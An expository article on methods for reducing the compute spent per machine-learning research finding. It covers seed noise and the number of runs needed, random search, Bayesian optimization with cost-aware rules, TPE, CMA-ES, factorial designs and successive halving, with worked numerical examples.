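# Experiment selection and search methods that reduce the compute needed per research result

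## What an experiment costs and where compute can be saved

Experiment selection and search methods are techniques for getting more machine-learning results out of a fixed amount of computing power. Researchers have to make dozens of choices before training a neural network. Theory settles few of them, so researchers mostly train a model with each option and compare the results, which can take a large part of a project's compute. Some methods decide which options to try. Others reduce the compute each trial needs by stopping it early, running it on a smaller model, starting it from an existing model, or replacing it with a prediction. The basic ideas are mostly older than large language models, but their users are changing, and several groups in 2026 write about software agents that propose and run experiments themselves.

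### A single experiment

A neural network has many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes step by step to improve the network's predictions on a body of data. The loss measures how bad the predictions are. For a language model, it is high when the model gave little probability to the word that came next. Because a network can memorise its training data, researchers compare models by validation loss, the loss on data not used in training. A hyperparameter is a setting that the researcher fixes before training, such as the number of layers or the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights).

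An experiment tests a candidate, meaning one idea or setting, by training one model with it and another without it (the baseline) and comparing the two. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), which describes how the company built a language model with 3 billion weights, gives a typical set-up. The team tested most changes by training a model with 1 billion weights on 45 billion tokens (word pieces), which took about a day and a half on eight H100 graphics processors (GPUs), or roughly 290 GPU-hours. The team changed one thing at a time, kept what helped, and tested the next change against the improved baseline. It ran over 100 such tests, which together with debugging took 161,280 GPU-hours, compared with 276,480 for the final model.

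Validation loss is a convenient measure, but it can mislead. Hugging Face points out that training on Wikipedia gives a lower loss than training on ordinary web pages because encyclopedia text is easier to predict, which doesn't make the resulting model more capable. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a worse case. Replacing a standard component of the Transformer, the usual language-model design, with a published alternative raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered average accuracy on twelve question-answering and reasoning tests by 16 percentage points. A search that ranked candidates by loss alone would have put this one close to the baseline.

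### Why one finding takes many runs

Most candidate changes do not improve the model. Zhao and colleagues compared a baseline model with 1.2 billion weights to 19 modified versions, all trained with the same recipe. Each modification had been published as an improvement. Six scored better than the baseline, six scored worse, and seven fell within the noise. Only two improvements remained after a correction for multiple comparisons, and one of those failed to train at 3 billion weights in all three attempts. The recipe was not tuned for each change, so tuning might have made that one work, but it would have required more runs.

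Noise is the other reason. A run starts from random weights and sees its data in random order, and a number called the seed fixes both. The same recipe with a different seed ends somewhere else: in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) the final loss of a model with 300 million weights varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.008. A candidate that improves the loss by 0.005 in a single run may simply have had a good start. To tell a true difference $\Delta$ from noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, each side of the comparison needs about

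$$n \approx 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx 16\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs, if one accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching a real effect. *What Broke & Why* (2026) works this out for reinforcement learning on language models, a later stage of training that rewards good answers. With a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a 5-point gain needs 16 seeds on each side, a 3-point gain 44, and a 2-point gain about 99.

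Hardly anyone runs as many seeds as a reliable comparison needs. *SPICE* (2026), which presents a method for training one model across many machines, used a single seed per configuration because of the cost and spent the budget on tuning hyperparameters. That is defensible when the gains are large relative to the noise, but with smaller gains a single seed can make a useless change look like an improvement. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) cites a study that ran unchanged code 693 times and estimated that its one-seed check would accept about one in seven useless changes as improvements.

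A compromise is to repeat only the doubtful cases. In *AutoScientists* (2026), a system of cooperating agents accepts a gain at once if it exceeds two standard deviations of the measured noise. If the gain is smaller, the system reruns the candidate with a second seed, and both runs must beat the current best. This takes little extra compute but is fairly lenient, because a change with no effect still passes about one time in four if the current best score is typical for its recipe.

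Each finding also takes more compute as a project goes on. *Rehearse* (2026) analyses logs of agent-run optimization in which 70% of the agent's changes helped in the first two iterations and 43% from the sixth onward. The average gain among the changes that helped fell from 3.6% to 0.3%. If the noise stays the same, a gain twelve times smaller needs 144 times as many repeats to establish.

### The accounting

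All of this fits into one expression, in GPU-hours:

$$\text{compute per finding} = \frac{\text{candidates tried} \times \text{cost per run} \times \text{repeats} + \text{confirmation runs}}{\text{findings confirmed}}$$

A confirmation run checks whether the chosen candidate works at full scale, meaning the size and training length at which the result has to hold. Baseline runs also belong in the numerator, but they usually add little because one baseline serves many candidates.

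In the study by Zhao and colleagues, each run at 1.2 billion weights occupied eight processors for about 16 hours, or 128 processor-hours. Twenty versions, plus two extra seeds for three of them, come to 26 runs and about 3,300 processor-hours. A run at 3 billion weights took two eight-processor machines about three days, or roughly 1,150 processor-hours, and ten of these finished. The study therefore used at least 14,800 processor-hours to find one change that passed the strict test at the smaller size and trained stably at the larger. Learning that the other changes fail is also useful, but it doesn't produce a better model. The initial screening used less than a quarter of the total compute.

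To compare methods, we can use a rounder example of 64 candidates that each take 64 GPU-hours at full scale. Running them all once takes 4,096 GPU-hours, and a single confirmation run takes 64. A search that runs every candidate at full scale already has a full-scale result for its winner, but one that picks its winner from evidence that took less compute must add the confirmation run. These figures are realistic for small-model research. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,653 experiments that had used 171,862 H100 GPU-hours, an average of about 65 each. Compute use varied widely, from about 16 GPU-hours for tests of how fast a finished model runs to about 407 for reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

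| Term | What lowers it | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates tried | Choosing each candidate in the light of earlier results; using language models to propose better ones; predicting results so that weak candidates never run | 16 candidates instead of 64: 1,024 GPU-hours |
| Cost per run | Stopping weak runs early; extrapolating partial runs; training small models or on less data; starting from a checkpoint, the saved state of an earlier run | 8 GPU-hours per run instead of 64: 512, plus 64 to confirm |
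| Repeats | Repeating only the doubtful candidates | A second seed for the best eight only: 4,608, against 8,192 for a second seed throughout |
| Confirmation runs | Very little, if the result has to hold at full scale | 64 for each candidate that reaches this stage |

The savings from running fewer candidates and from using less compute per run multiply. Sixteen candidates at 8 GPU-hours each take 128 GPU-hours, 32 times less than 4,096. The confirmation run, which is still necessary, adds 64 GPU-hours. That brings the total to 192, a third of which is the confirmation run, and reduces the saving to about 21-fold.

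Reducing the compute per run can also reduce the number of findings, because such runs have lower fidelity, meaning that they resemble the full-scale run less closely in training length, model size or data. Hugging Face, for example, ran some tests on its full-size model with 100 billion tokens, under 1% of the 11 trillion used in the final run. Suppose low fidelity makes the 192-GPU-hour search choose wrongly half the time. The compute per finding then doubles to 384 GPU-hours. This is still far below 4,096, but a method's saving on runs overstates its saving per finding.

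### Why automated research sharpens the problem

When people wrote every experiment by hand, their time limited how many candidates were ready to run. Agents have loosened that limit. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) observe that proposing or modifying code can be quick, while running it can take hours to days of GPU time and sometimes far more. They conclude that progress depends mainly on deciding which candidates get the compute, and they build models that make this choice before anything runs. Wang and colleagues likewise write that agents' ability to propose experiments "outpaces their capacity to execute them". The agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) used about 2,400 GPU-hours over ten weeks and some 150 jobs. Running each of the example's 64 candidates once would have taken more GPU-hours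 than that.

Extra GPU-hours may help little when an agent uses them on the wrong runs. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), a coding agent repeated eight research tasks on faster processors under a matched budget, and an automated reviewer's average score for the resulting papers fell from 4.51 to 4.26. The paper concludes that the agent was limited by its experiment design, not by compute. The scores are weak evidence, though, because the same study found that automated reviewers over-credit papers written by agents.

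*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how much compute better experiment choices can save. Human experts and language models received the same research problems, a limit of 40 H100 GPU-hours, and the same coding agent to run the experiments they described. A participant who reached the expert's score with half the compute had a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its choices therefore roughly halved the compute needed to match the expert on these tasks, though the interval is wide and the tasks gave quick feedback.

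### Random search, the baseline

The compute a search method saves is usually measured against random search, in which the researcher sets a range for each hyperparameter, draws candidates at random from those ranges, runs them all and keeps the best. Random search is a stronger baseline than it may seem. *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) showed that it usually beats the older method, grid search, which picks a few values for each hyperparameter and runs every combination.

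Random search can do better than grid search on the same budget because most hyperparameters hardly matter on any given problem. Suppose there are two hyperparameters, only the learning rate affects the result, and the budget is nine runs. A three-by-three grid tries three learning rates, each of them three times, while nine random draws try nine different learning rates. The gap grows with the number of hyperparameters. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives an example with 60 runs and six hyperparameters, where a grid can try only about two values of each and random search tries 60.

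Bergstra and Bengio found that researchers generally cannot know in advance which settings matter, so they cannot build a grid on those alone. They tuned a small neural network with seven hyperparameters on eight image-classification data sets, and between one and four of the seven mattered, depending on the data. The learning rate always mattered, while the number of hidden units might matter on one data set and a penalty on large weights on another. Random searches of 8 trials matched or beat earlier grid searches that had averaged 100 trials.

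The arithmetic of random search is simple too. If a fraction $v$ of all possible candidates is good enough, the chance that at least one of $T$ random draws is good enough is

$$P = 1 - (1 - v)^T$$

and the number of hyperparameters appears nowhere in it. With 64 draws, the chance of hitting the best 5% of the space is about 96%, and the chance of hitting the best 1% is about 47%. What can go wrong is $v$ itself. The survey *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that in general the good region shrinks exponentially as more settings matter, and suggests that random search looks so strong on some well-known benchmarks because researchers had already tuned the search space there.

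In the running example, testing a random 16 of the 64 candidates takes 1,024 GPU-hours, with a 1/4 probability of including the best candidate and a 0.69 probability of including at least one of the best four. A selection method that also tests 16 candidates saves compute only if it beats those odds. Reported savings therefore depend heavily on the choice of baseline. A method that needs 8 trials where a grid needs 100 looks more than twelve times as efficient, but on the networks that Bergstra and Bengio tested, 8 random trials would have done as well.

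Random search is also practical because its trials are independent. A team can run them all at once, stop at any point, add more later, or lose a few to a crashed machine without spoiling the design. The disadvantage is that the choice of each trial ignores the results of the others. When Bergstra and Bengio moved to a deeper kind of network with up to 32 hyperparameters, 128 random trials found a better model than human experts had on one of eight data sets, an equally good one on four and a worse one on three. The experts had used 41 trials on average, looking at each batch of results before deciding what to run next and applying what they learned on one data set to others.

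## Choosing the next experiment from earlier results

The human experts in Bergstra and Bengio's comparison looked at each batch of results before choosing the next. Bayesian optimization automates that habit. The survey *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* traces it to work by Jonas Močkus in the 1970s, and credits three papers from the early 2010s with making it popular for tuning neural networks. The search is a loop:

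1. Run a few candidates drawn at random.
2. Fit a surrogate model to the results. This is a cheap statistical model that predicts the loss of any candidate and attaches an uncertainty to the prediction.
3. Score the untried candidates with an acquisition function, a rule that turns each prediction and its uncertainty into a single number.
4. Run the candidate with the best score, add its result to the data and return to step 2.

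Steps 2 and 3 normally take very little compute compared with a training run, but the random start uses up part of the compute budget. Optuna, a popular tuning library, begins with 10 random runs by default. That is reasonable in a search of 200 runs, but a search of 16 has only six runs left to be chosen using the model.

### Surrogate models

A Gaussian process starts from the assumption that similar candidates give similar losses. A function called the kernel says how similar two candidates are. Given the losses $\mathbf{y}$ of the past runs, the prediction for a new candidate $x$ has mean and variance

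$$\mu(x) = m + \mathbf{k}^\top (K + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 I)^{-1}(\mathbf{y} - m), \qquad \sigma^2(x) = \kappa(x,x) - \mathbf{k}^\top (K + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}$$

Here $m$ is the loss expected before seeing any result, $\kappa$ is the kernel, and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the variance of the noise between seeds. The matrix $K$ contains the kernel's value for each pair of past runs, and the vector $\mathbf{k}$ contains its value for the new candidate and each past run.

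Suppose there is a single past run and no noise. Before that run, the expected loss for every candidate was 2.60, give or take 0.10, and the run's loss was 2.50. A common kernel gives two candidates $r$ units apart a correlation of $e^{-r^2/2}$. If one unit is a factor of four in learning rate, doubling the learning rate is a change of half a unit. The correlation is then 0.88, and the model predicts a loss of 2.51 with an uncertainty of 0.05. Multiplying the learning rate by 16 is a change of two units, so the correlation drops to 0.14 and the prediction is 2.59 with an uncertainty of 0.10, almost the same as before the run. The fitting procedure can also estimate the unit for each hyperparameter from the results. A very long unit means that the hyperparameter hardly matters, so researchers can learn from the fit which hyperparameters matter, which Bergstra and Bengio found they could not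 know beforehand.

The computation grows with the cube of the number of runs and becomes awkward after a few thousand, but that hardly matters when each run takes 64 GPU-hours. A more serious limitation for research, also raised in the survey, is that good kernels are hard to design for spaces with many dimensions, for choices between unordered options such as two optimizers, and for settings that exist only if another setting has a certain value.

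SMAC, a widely used tuning package, can use a random forest instead. A regression tree sorts candidates by a series of yes-or-no questions ("is the learning rate above 0.001?") and predicts the average loss of the past runs with the same answers. A forest contains many such trees, each fitted to a different random resample of the past runs. According to *On Hyperparameter Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2020), SMAC uses the average of the trees' predictions as $\mu$ and their variance as $\sigma^2$. Trees handle unordered and conditional settings easily, and fitting them takes far less computation than fitting a Gaussian process when there are many runs. Their uncertainty estimates are cruder, because each tree predicts a constant loss beyond the outermost run and the trees can make similar predictions in regions with no past runs.

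### Expected improvement

The best-known acquisition function is expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best loss so far, $f^*$, counting a failure to beat it as zero:

$$\mathrm{EI} = (f^* - \mu)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{f^* - \mu}{\sigma}$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\varphi$ its density. The first term favors a low predicted loss, and the second favors uncertainty.

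Suppose the best loss so far is 2.50. Candidate A has a predicted loss of 2.48 with an uncertainty of 0.01, so $z = 2$ and its expected improvement is about 0.020. Candidate B has a predicted loss of 2.52, worse than the current best, but an uncertainty of 0.10, so $z = -0.2$ and its expected improvement is about 0.031. B has the higher expected improvement because its loss may turn out much lower than 2.50, and if it turns out higher, the researcher keeps the current best.

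Other rules can select a different candidate. Probability of improvement uses only the chance of any gain, which is 98% for A and 42% for B, so it picks A. The lower confidence bound picks the candidate with the smallest $\mu - \eta\sigma$, where the researcher sets $\eta$. Here it switches from A to B once $\eta$ passes 0.44. Thompson sampling draws one random loss for each candidate from the surrogate's predictions and runs the candidate with the lowest draw. If the two predictions are independent, it would choose B about a third of the time.

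### Counting compute

Expected improvement ignores how long a run takes. If A has an expected improvement of 0.020 and takes 64 GPU-hours, and B has 0.030 and takes 128, then A offers more per GPU-hour. Xie, Astudillo and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index*, call expected improvement divided by cost the most popular cost-aware rule, and it often works well. They also cite a proof that it can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy, because it keeps sampling candidates that take little compute but have little value. When all runs cost the same, the rule's choice doesn't depend on how much they cost.

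Their alternative comes from an economics problem called Pandora's box. Each of several closed boxes has a known distribution of prizes and a price for opening it, and you may open as many as you like but keep only the best prize. Martin Weitzman solved the problem in 1979 by giving each box a fair value. For a hyperparameter setting, the fair value is the loss $g$ at which the run's expected improvement over $g$ equals its cost. The optimal policy is to keep opening the box with the best fair value, and to stop when the best result so far beats the fair value of every unopened box. The proof assumes that the boxes are independent. Results from different hyperparameter settings are correlated, so Xie, Astudillo and colleagues recompute the fair values from the surrogate after every run and give up the guarantee of optimality.

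To use this, one has to say how much loss 64 GPU-hours are worth. For A and B, with 2.500 in hand, the answer changes the decision:

| Value of 64 GPU-hours, in loss | Fair value of A | Fair value of B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 2.489 | 2.471 | Run B |
| 0.015 | 2.495 | 2.498 | Run A |
| 0.021 | 2.501 | 2.524 | Stop |

Ranking by improvement per GPU-hour puts A first in all three rows. In the first row, starting with B is better because A can still be run if B does poorly. The expected gain from the whole sequence, net of compute, is about 0.017 when starting with B and 0.014 when starting with A.

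The last row is the stopping rule that Xie, Cai and colleagues (2025) study in *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization*, which ends the search when no candidate's expected improvement is worth the compute. They prove that, with a suitable acquisition function, a search under this rule does no worse on average than stopping after the first run, when compute is added to the regret (how much worse the chosen candidate is than the best one available). They found that many common combinations of acquisition function and stopping rule fail to meet even this standard in practice, since people designed most stopping rules without compute in mind. Xie and Cai's rule is hard to apply because few research teams could say how many GPU-hours a 0.01 reduction in validation loss is worth, and the table shows that the decision to stop can depend on that number.

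Information-based rules instead choose the run expected to reveal the most about where the best candidate lies. Entropy search tracks the probability that each candidate is the best, and chooses runs that should concentrate those probabilities on a few candidates. It may therefore run a candidate that is not expected to be the best. A variant called Fabolas divides the expected information by the predicted training time and also chooses how much of the training data to use, so it can use short runs to learn about long ones. The survey reports that information-based rules need fewer runs but more computation per decision and more complicated code.

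### Methods that do not predict the loss

The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) models how good and poor candidates are distributed, rather than predicting a loss from each candidate. *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator* (Watanabe, 2023) describes how each round works. TPE splits the past runs into a good group, for instance the best 15% (three runs out of 20), and the rest. It fits a smooth density to each group, $l(x)$ for the good runs and $g(x)$ for the others. It then draws new candidates from $l$ and runs the one with the largest ratio $l(x)/g(x)$.

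The ratio works because of Bayes' rule. If a fraction $\gamma$ of the runs is good, the probability that a candidate at $x$ belongs to the good group is

$$\frac{\gamma\, l(x)}{\gamma\, l(x) + (1-\gamma)\, g(x)}$$

which rises whenever $l/g$ rises. With $\gamma = 0.15$, a ratio of 4 means a probability of about 41%. TPE is thus maximizing the probability of improvement over a threshold. Its inventors described it as maximizing expected improvement, but Watanabe points out that under TPE's assumptions the two rank candidates identically. This makes TPE inclined to search near what has already worked. In the example above it would lean towards A. The "tree" in the name refers to conditional settings, such as a dropout rate for a third layer that exists only in networks with three layers.

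CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, samples experiments from a multivariate normal distribution over the hyperparameters, without a surrogate or an acquisition function. The distribution has a mean $\mathbf{m}$, a step size $\sigma$ and a covariance matrix $C$ that determines its shape. According to *Maximum Likelihood-based Online Adaptation of Hyper-parameters in CMA-ES* (2014), each generation draws candidates from this distribution, runs them, and moves the mean towards the best of them. The covariance then stretches along the directions of the successful steps. If high learning rates did well together with large batches, the next candidates spread further along that diagonal. In the step-size rule given by *EvoGrad* (2025), $\sigma$ grows when the accumulated path of recent moves is longer than a random walk would produce and shrinks when it is shorter.

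CMA-ES only needs a ranking of the candidates, and it parallelizes easily within a generation. But it needs many runs to learn. With 10 hyperparameters, the covariance matrix has 55 distinct entries, and 64 runs in generations of 10 allow six updates. It suits settings where each trial takes minutes and all the hyperparameters are continuous.

### Running candidates in parallel

Bayesian optimization in its original form runs one candidate at a time, which is too slow for most teams. Running several at once shortens the search, but each choice is then based on fewer results. If all 64 runs in a search start together, there are no earlier results to guide the choices, so the method amounts to random search.

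The highest-scoring candidates for a batch tend to be similar, so running all of them reveals little more than running one. The survey describes several ways to avoid this. One is to treat each unfinished run as if it had already returned its predicted loss, which reduces the uncertainty around it and moves the next choice elsewhere. Another is to average over several simulated results for the unfinished runs. Thompson sampling spreads out its choices without such adjustments because every draw is random. Starting a new run whenever a machine becomes free also helps, because a search that waits for whole batches leaves machines idle until the slowest run has finished.

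Theoretical estimates of how much a search loses by running experiments in parallel have fallen. Kandasamy, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2017) argued in *Asynchronous Parallel Bayesian Optimisation via Thompson Sampling* that $n$ runs spread over many machines are essentially equivalent to $n$ runs in sequence. However, the known guarantees for widely used batch methods still worsened by a factor that depended on $Q$, the number of results outstanding. Takeno and Iwazaki (2026) removed that factor for a batched form of Thompson sampling in *Improved Regret Analysis for Parallel Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*. For a smooth loss, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the older bound on the summed regret of $T$ runs grows like $\sqrt{QT}$ and the new one like $Q + \sqrt{T}$. With 1,024 runs and 16 outstanding, the older bound gives 128 and the new one 48, compared with 32 for a fully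 sequential search. These are upper bounds, so they are a poor guide to the typical loss.

*Scalable Global Optimization via Local Bayesian Optimization* (2019) presents TuRBO, a method that concentrates its search near good candidates, and tests it on a simulated robot-pushing task with batches of 1 to 64. The speed-up was nearly linear in batch size, so batching did almost no damage. With batches of 64, each search took 12,800 samples, which left 200 rounds of learning. A team with 64 training runs and 16 machines gets only four rounds, so I would not expect the robot result to carry over to that case. The $Q$ term in the new bound also suggests this, since it matters most when $T$ is small.

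### Changing several things at once

Hugging Face's team changed one thing at a time, which is how most people would test seven candidate changes to a recipe. One run serves as the baseline and seven more each include a single change. Statisticians have known since the 1940s that the same eight runs can yield much more precise answers. Write + for a run that includes a change and − for one that does not:

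| Run | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | + | + | + | − |
| 2 | + | − | − | − | − | + | + |
| 3 | − | + | − | − | + | − | + |
| 4 | + | + | − | + | − | − | − |
| 5 | − | − | + | + | − | − | + |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | + | − | − |
| 7 | − | + | + | − | − | + | − |
| 8 | + | + | + | + | + | + | + |

Columns A to C list every combination of three changes, and the other columns are products of these (D is A times B, for example). The estimated effect of A is the average loss of the four runs with A minus the average loss of the four without it. The other changes cancel out because each is present in two runs of each group. Every run contributes to the estimate of every effect.

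If a single run has noise variance $\sigma^2$, the difference between two averages of four runs has variance $\sigma^2/4 + \sigma^2/4 = \sigma^2/2$. Changing one thing at a time compares two single runs, so the variance is $2\sigma^2$, four times as large. Matching the precision of the eight-run design would require running everything four times, or 32 runs in total. At 64 GPU-hours a run, that is 2,048 GPU-hours instead of 512.

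However, the design cannot distinguish the effect of one change from certain interactions between others. In the table, B and D are either both present or both absent in all four runs with A, while exactly one of them is present in all four runs without it. If B and D help only in combination, the estimated effect of A will include part of their gain. Each of the seven estimated effects is mixed with the interactions of three such pairs. Stat-Ease, which sells software for designing experiments, warns that people who put seven factors into eight runs often overlook this. The problem matters in machine learning, where the best learning rate commonly depends on the batch size and many other parts of the training recipe.

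Eight more runs with every sign reversed fix most of the problem. This flips A but leaves the product of B and D unchanged, so the two sets of runs together separate the effect of A from the interaction of B and D. Some interactions between pairs of changes remain mixed with each other. The total of 16 runs is still half of 32, and the variance falls to $\sigma^2/4$.

Changing one thing at a time and keeping each change that helps works well when noise is small relative to the effects, the effects simply add up, and the aim is a better recipe more than an exact measurement. This method also loses fewer results when a change makes training diverge. In the eight-run design, each change is present in half the runs, so one such change ruins four results.

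### What noise costs

Detecting a difference $\Delta$ takes about $16\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ runs on each side, where $\sigma$ is the seed noise. For the 300-million-weight model, which has a seed noise of 0.008, detecting a gain of 0.005 takes 41 runs with the change and 41 without. If each run took 64 GPU-hours, the 82 runs would use about 5,250 GPU-hours, more than the 64-candidate search uses when every candidate runs once.

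Testing seven changes separately against a shared baseline takes 328 runs at this rate. Eleven repeats of the eight-run design take 88 runs and put 44 on each side of every comparison. If the interactions between changes are small, I know of no method that gets the same precision with fewer runs.

Shared random seeds are another way to reduce the number. The researcher trains both versions from the same starting weights and on the same data order, then looks at the difference within each pair. If the two results in a pair have correlation $\rho$, the difference has variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, and the number of runs on each side becomes about

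$$n \approx 16\,(1-\rho)\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Pairing cuts the 41 runs to about 10 at $\rho = 0.75$ and saves nothing at $\rho = 0$. The correlation is likely to be highest for small adjustments to a setting. A new architecture often has weights of a different shape, so the two versions can share only the data order, not their starting weights. A pilot of about ten pairs gives a rough estimate of $\rho$. If much of the noise comes from the test, scoring both models on the same questions helps in the same way.

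Repeating every candidate equally often also wastes runs. Take six candidates with true scores of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, measured with a noise of 1. Separating the best from the second best takes about 400 runs of each, but separating the best from the worst takes only 16 of each. Equal repeats would use 2,400 runs, while repeats matched to each gap would use about 1,000. Nobody knows the gaps in advance, so the allocation has to adapt to the results. Qin and Russo (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments*, study top-two Thompson sampling. This method draws scores for all the candidates from the current beliefs, and repeats the draw until two different candidates have ranked first. It calls them the leader and the challenger, then measures the leader with a fixed probability and otherwise the challenger. Clearly inferior candidates get fewer measurements as results come in. In a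 simulation with these six scores, the experiments were much shorter than under a rule that explores all candidates other than the leader equally.

Their theory assumes that the benefit of choosing the right candidate far outweighs the resources the experiments use. They say it does not suit cases where experiments need a lot of resources relative to that benefit, or where the differences between candidates are almost undetectable. Large training runs often have both problems. It may then be a better use of compute to run a plausible candidate once, accept some mistakes and move on.

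Leaving noise out of the surrogate also distorts its predictions. A Gaussian process without the $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ term has to pass exactly through every result, so one lucky seed creates a false dip in the predicted loss, and the search places later runs near it. The lucky result also becomes $f^*$, so accurately predicted candidates appear to offer no improvement.

### Where the approach breaks

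With many hyperparameters there are too few runs to learn from. In a simple example from the survey, each important hyperparameter is good in one half of its range. Random search then needs 23 draws for a 95% chance of a good candidate if there are three such hyperparameters, and 191 if there are six. A surrogate does better only once past runs give some indication of which regions are good. In a large space almost every candidate is far from every past run, so the surrogate's predictions are all similar. The fair-value rule of Xie, Astudillo and colleagues showed its advantage on problems of moderate dimension. On very hard high-dimensional problems, it did about as poorly as the alternatives.

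The methods also have settings of their own, which can strongly affect how well they work. Lindauer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2021), who develop SMAC, call Bayesian optimization "fairly brittle to its own design choices" in *SMAC3*. Watanabe tried 1,024 configurations of TPE on 51 test problems. On one artificial test function, changing only the rule for how many runs count as good cut the number of runs needed to find the best region from about 500 to about 100. A safeguard that keeps TPE's densities from becoming too narrow helped on hyperparameter benchmarks but hurt on artificial functions. A team with a budget of 30 training runs has too few to tune these settings, so it has to rely on defaults chosen on other problems.

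A run that crashes because it diverges returns an infinite loss or none, and a Gaussian process cannot take infinity as an observation. TPE with its original weighting can put a crashed run in the bad group, and CMA-ES can rank it last, but Watanabe notes that a more refined weighting of TPE's good group breaks down if a result is infinite. One fix is to record the crash as the worst loss seen so far. Another is to estimate the chance that a candidate finishes and multiply its expected improvement by that. If B had a 40% chance of crashing, its score would fall from 0.031 to 0.018, and A would score higher even if both runs used the same compute. An eight-run factorial design that estimates the average and seven effects needs all eight results, so a single crash leaves too few to estimate them all.

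The most basic limit of the methods in this section is that the researcher must define the search space first. A kernel needs a distance between any two candidates, a tree needs features to split on, and CMA-ES needs coordinates. A researcher can easily specify a learning rate between 0.0001 and 0.01, but can't define a space of better ways for a model to handle long documents, because the candidates are ideas nobody has had yet and each may add new hyperparameters. Researchers have therefore used these methods mostly to tune ideas they already had. Language-model agents can propose new candidates by writing code, and are now starting to do the work of coming up with ideas, which had been left to people.

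## Stopping weak runs early

Bayesian optimization and other surrogate methods use a run's result only after the run finishes. But researchers can measure validation loss at any point in training, and a bad learning rate often shows within the first few percent of a run. Early-stopping methods use these intermediate losses to move compute from weak candidates to stronger ones. They start many candidates and finish only a few, whereas surrogate methods try to reduce the number of candidates run.

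### Successive halving

The basic method is successive halving. Karnin and colleagues proposed it in 2013 for choosing among options with noisy payoffs, and Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, applied it to training runs:

1. Draw a set of candidates at random and train each for a short time.
2. Measure every validation loss, keep the better half and stop the rest.
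3. Train the survivors until they have had twice as much training.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until one candidate is left, and train it to the end.

Each point at which the method compares runs is a rung. In the running example, with 64 candidates and a full-scale run of 64 GPU-hours, the rungs can sit at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 GPU-hours:

| Rung (GPU-hours per run) | Runs reaching it | GPU-hours added, survivors continue from checkpoints | GPU-hours added, survivors restart |
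|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| 8 | 8 | 32 | 64 |
| 16 | 4 | 32 | 64 |
| 32 | 2 | 32 | 64 |
| 64 | 1 | 32 | 64 |
| Total | | 256 | 448 |

Training all 64 candidates to the end takes 4,096 GPU-hours, so halving uses 16 times less compute if survivors continue and 9 times less if they restart. Halving needs no extra confirmation run because the last survivor has already trained at full scale. But half the candidates are dropped after 1 GPU-hour, 1.6% of a full run, so the saving is useful only if the eventual best candidate, or one nearly as good, is in the top 32 at that point.

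### When a partial run is enough

Jamieson and Talwalkar worked out when the early comparisons are reliable. Let $\nu_i$ be the final loss of candidate $i$, with candidates numbered from best to worst. The envelope $\gamma(t)$ bounds the gap between any candidate's loss after $t$ units of training and its final loss. It never increases with $t$, and it approaches zero if every loss converges.

Suppose the best candidate will end at 2.50 and a rival at 2.54. Once the envelope is below 0.02, the best candidate's current loss must be under 2.52 and the rival's over it, so their current order is their final order. In general, the current order of two candidates is final when the envelope is smaller than half the gap between their final losses. Let $t_i$ be the training time needed to reach this point when comparing candidate $i$ with the best. It is large for close rivals and small for much weaker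 candidates.

For $n$ candidates, halving is certain to return the best one if its total budget exceeds

$$2\lceil\log_2 n\rceil \,\max_{i\ge 2}\; i\,(1+t_i)$$

Uniform allocation trains all $n$ candidates for $t_2$, the time the hardest comparison requires, so it needs a budget of $n\,t_2$. Jamieson and Talwalkar prove that no smaller budget is enough on the worst learning curves. Halving drops most candidates before the hard comparisons come up. Its required budget includes a logarithmic factor because the method divides its budget equally among $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ rounds.

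Their example has evenly spaced final losses and an envelope that shrinks like $1/t$. The third-best candidate is then twice as far from the best as the second-best is, and takes half as long to tell apart. The product $i\,t_i$ is therefore largest for the second-best candidate, at $2t_2$, and the halving budget comes to about $4\log_2 n \cdot t_2$ against $n\,t_2$ for uniform allocation. Since $n$ evenly spaced candidates in a fixed range sit closer together as $n$ grows, $t_2$ is itself proportional to $n$, and the comparison becomes $4n\log_2 n$ against $n^2$:

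| Candidates | Halving, $4n\log_2 n$ | Uniform, $n^2$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1,536 | 4,096 | 2.7 |
| 1,024 | 40,960 | 1,048,576 | 25.6 |

If a 64-GPU-hour run is just long enough to separate the best two of 64 candidates, the first row is in GPU-hours, and the 256-GPU-hour schedule above has a sixth of the budget the theorem requires. The schedule may well find the best candidate anyway, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

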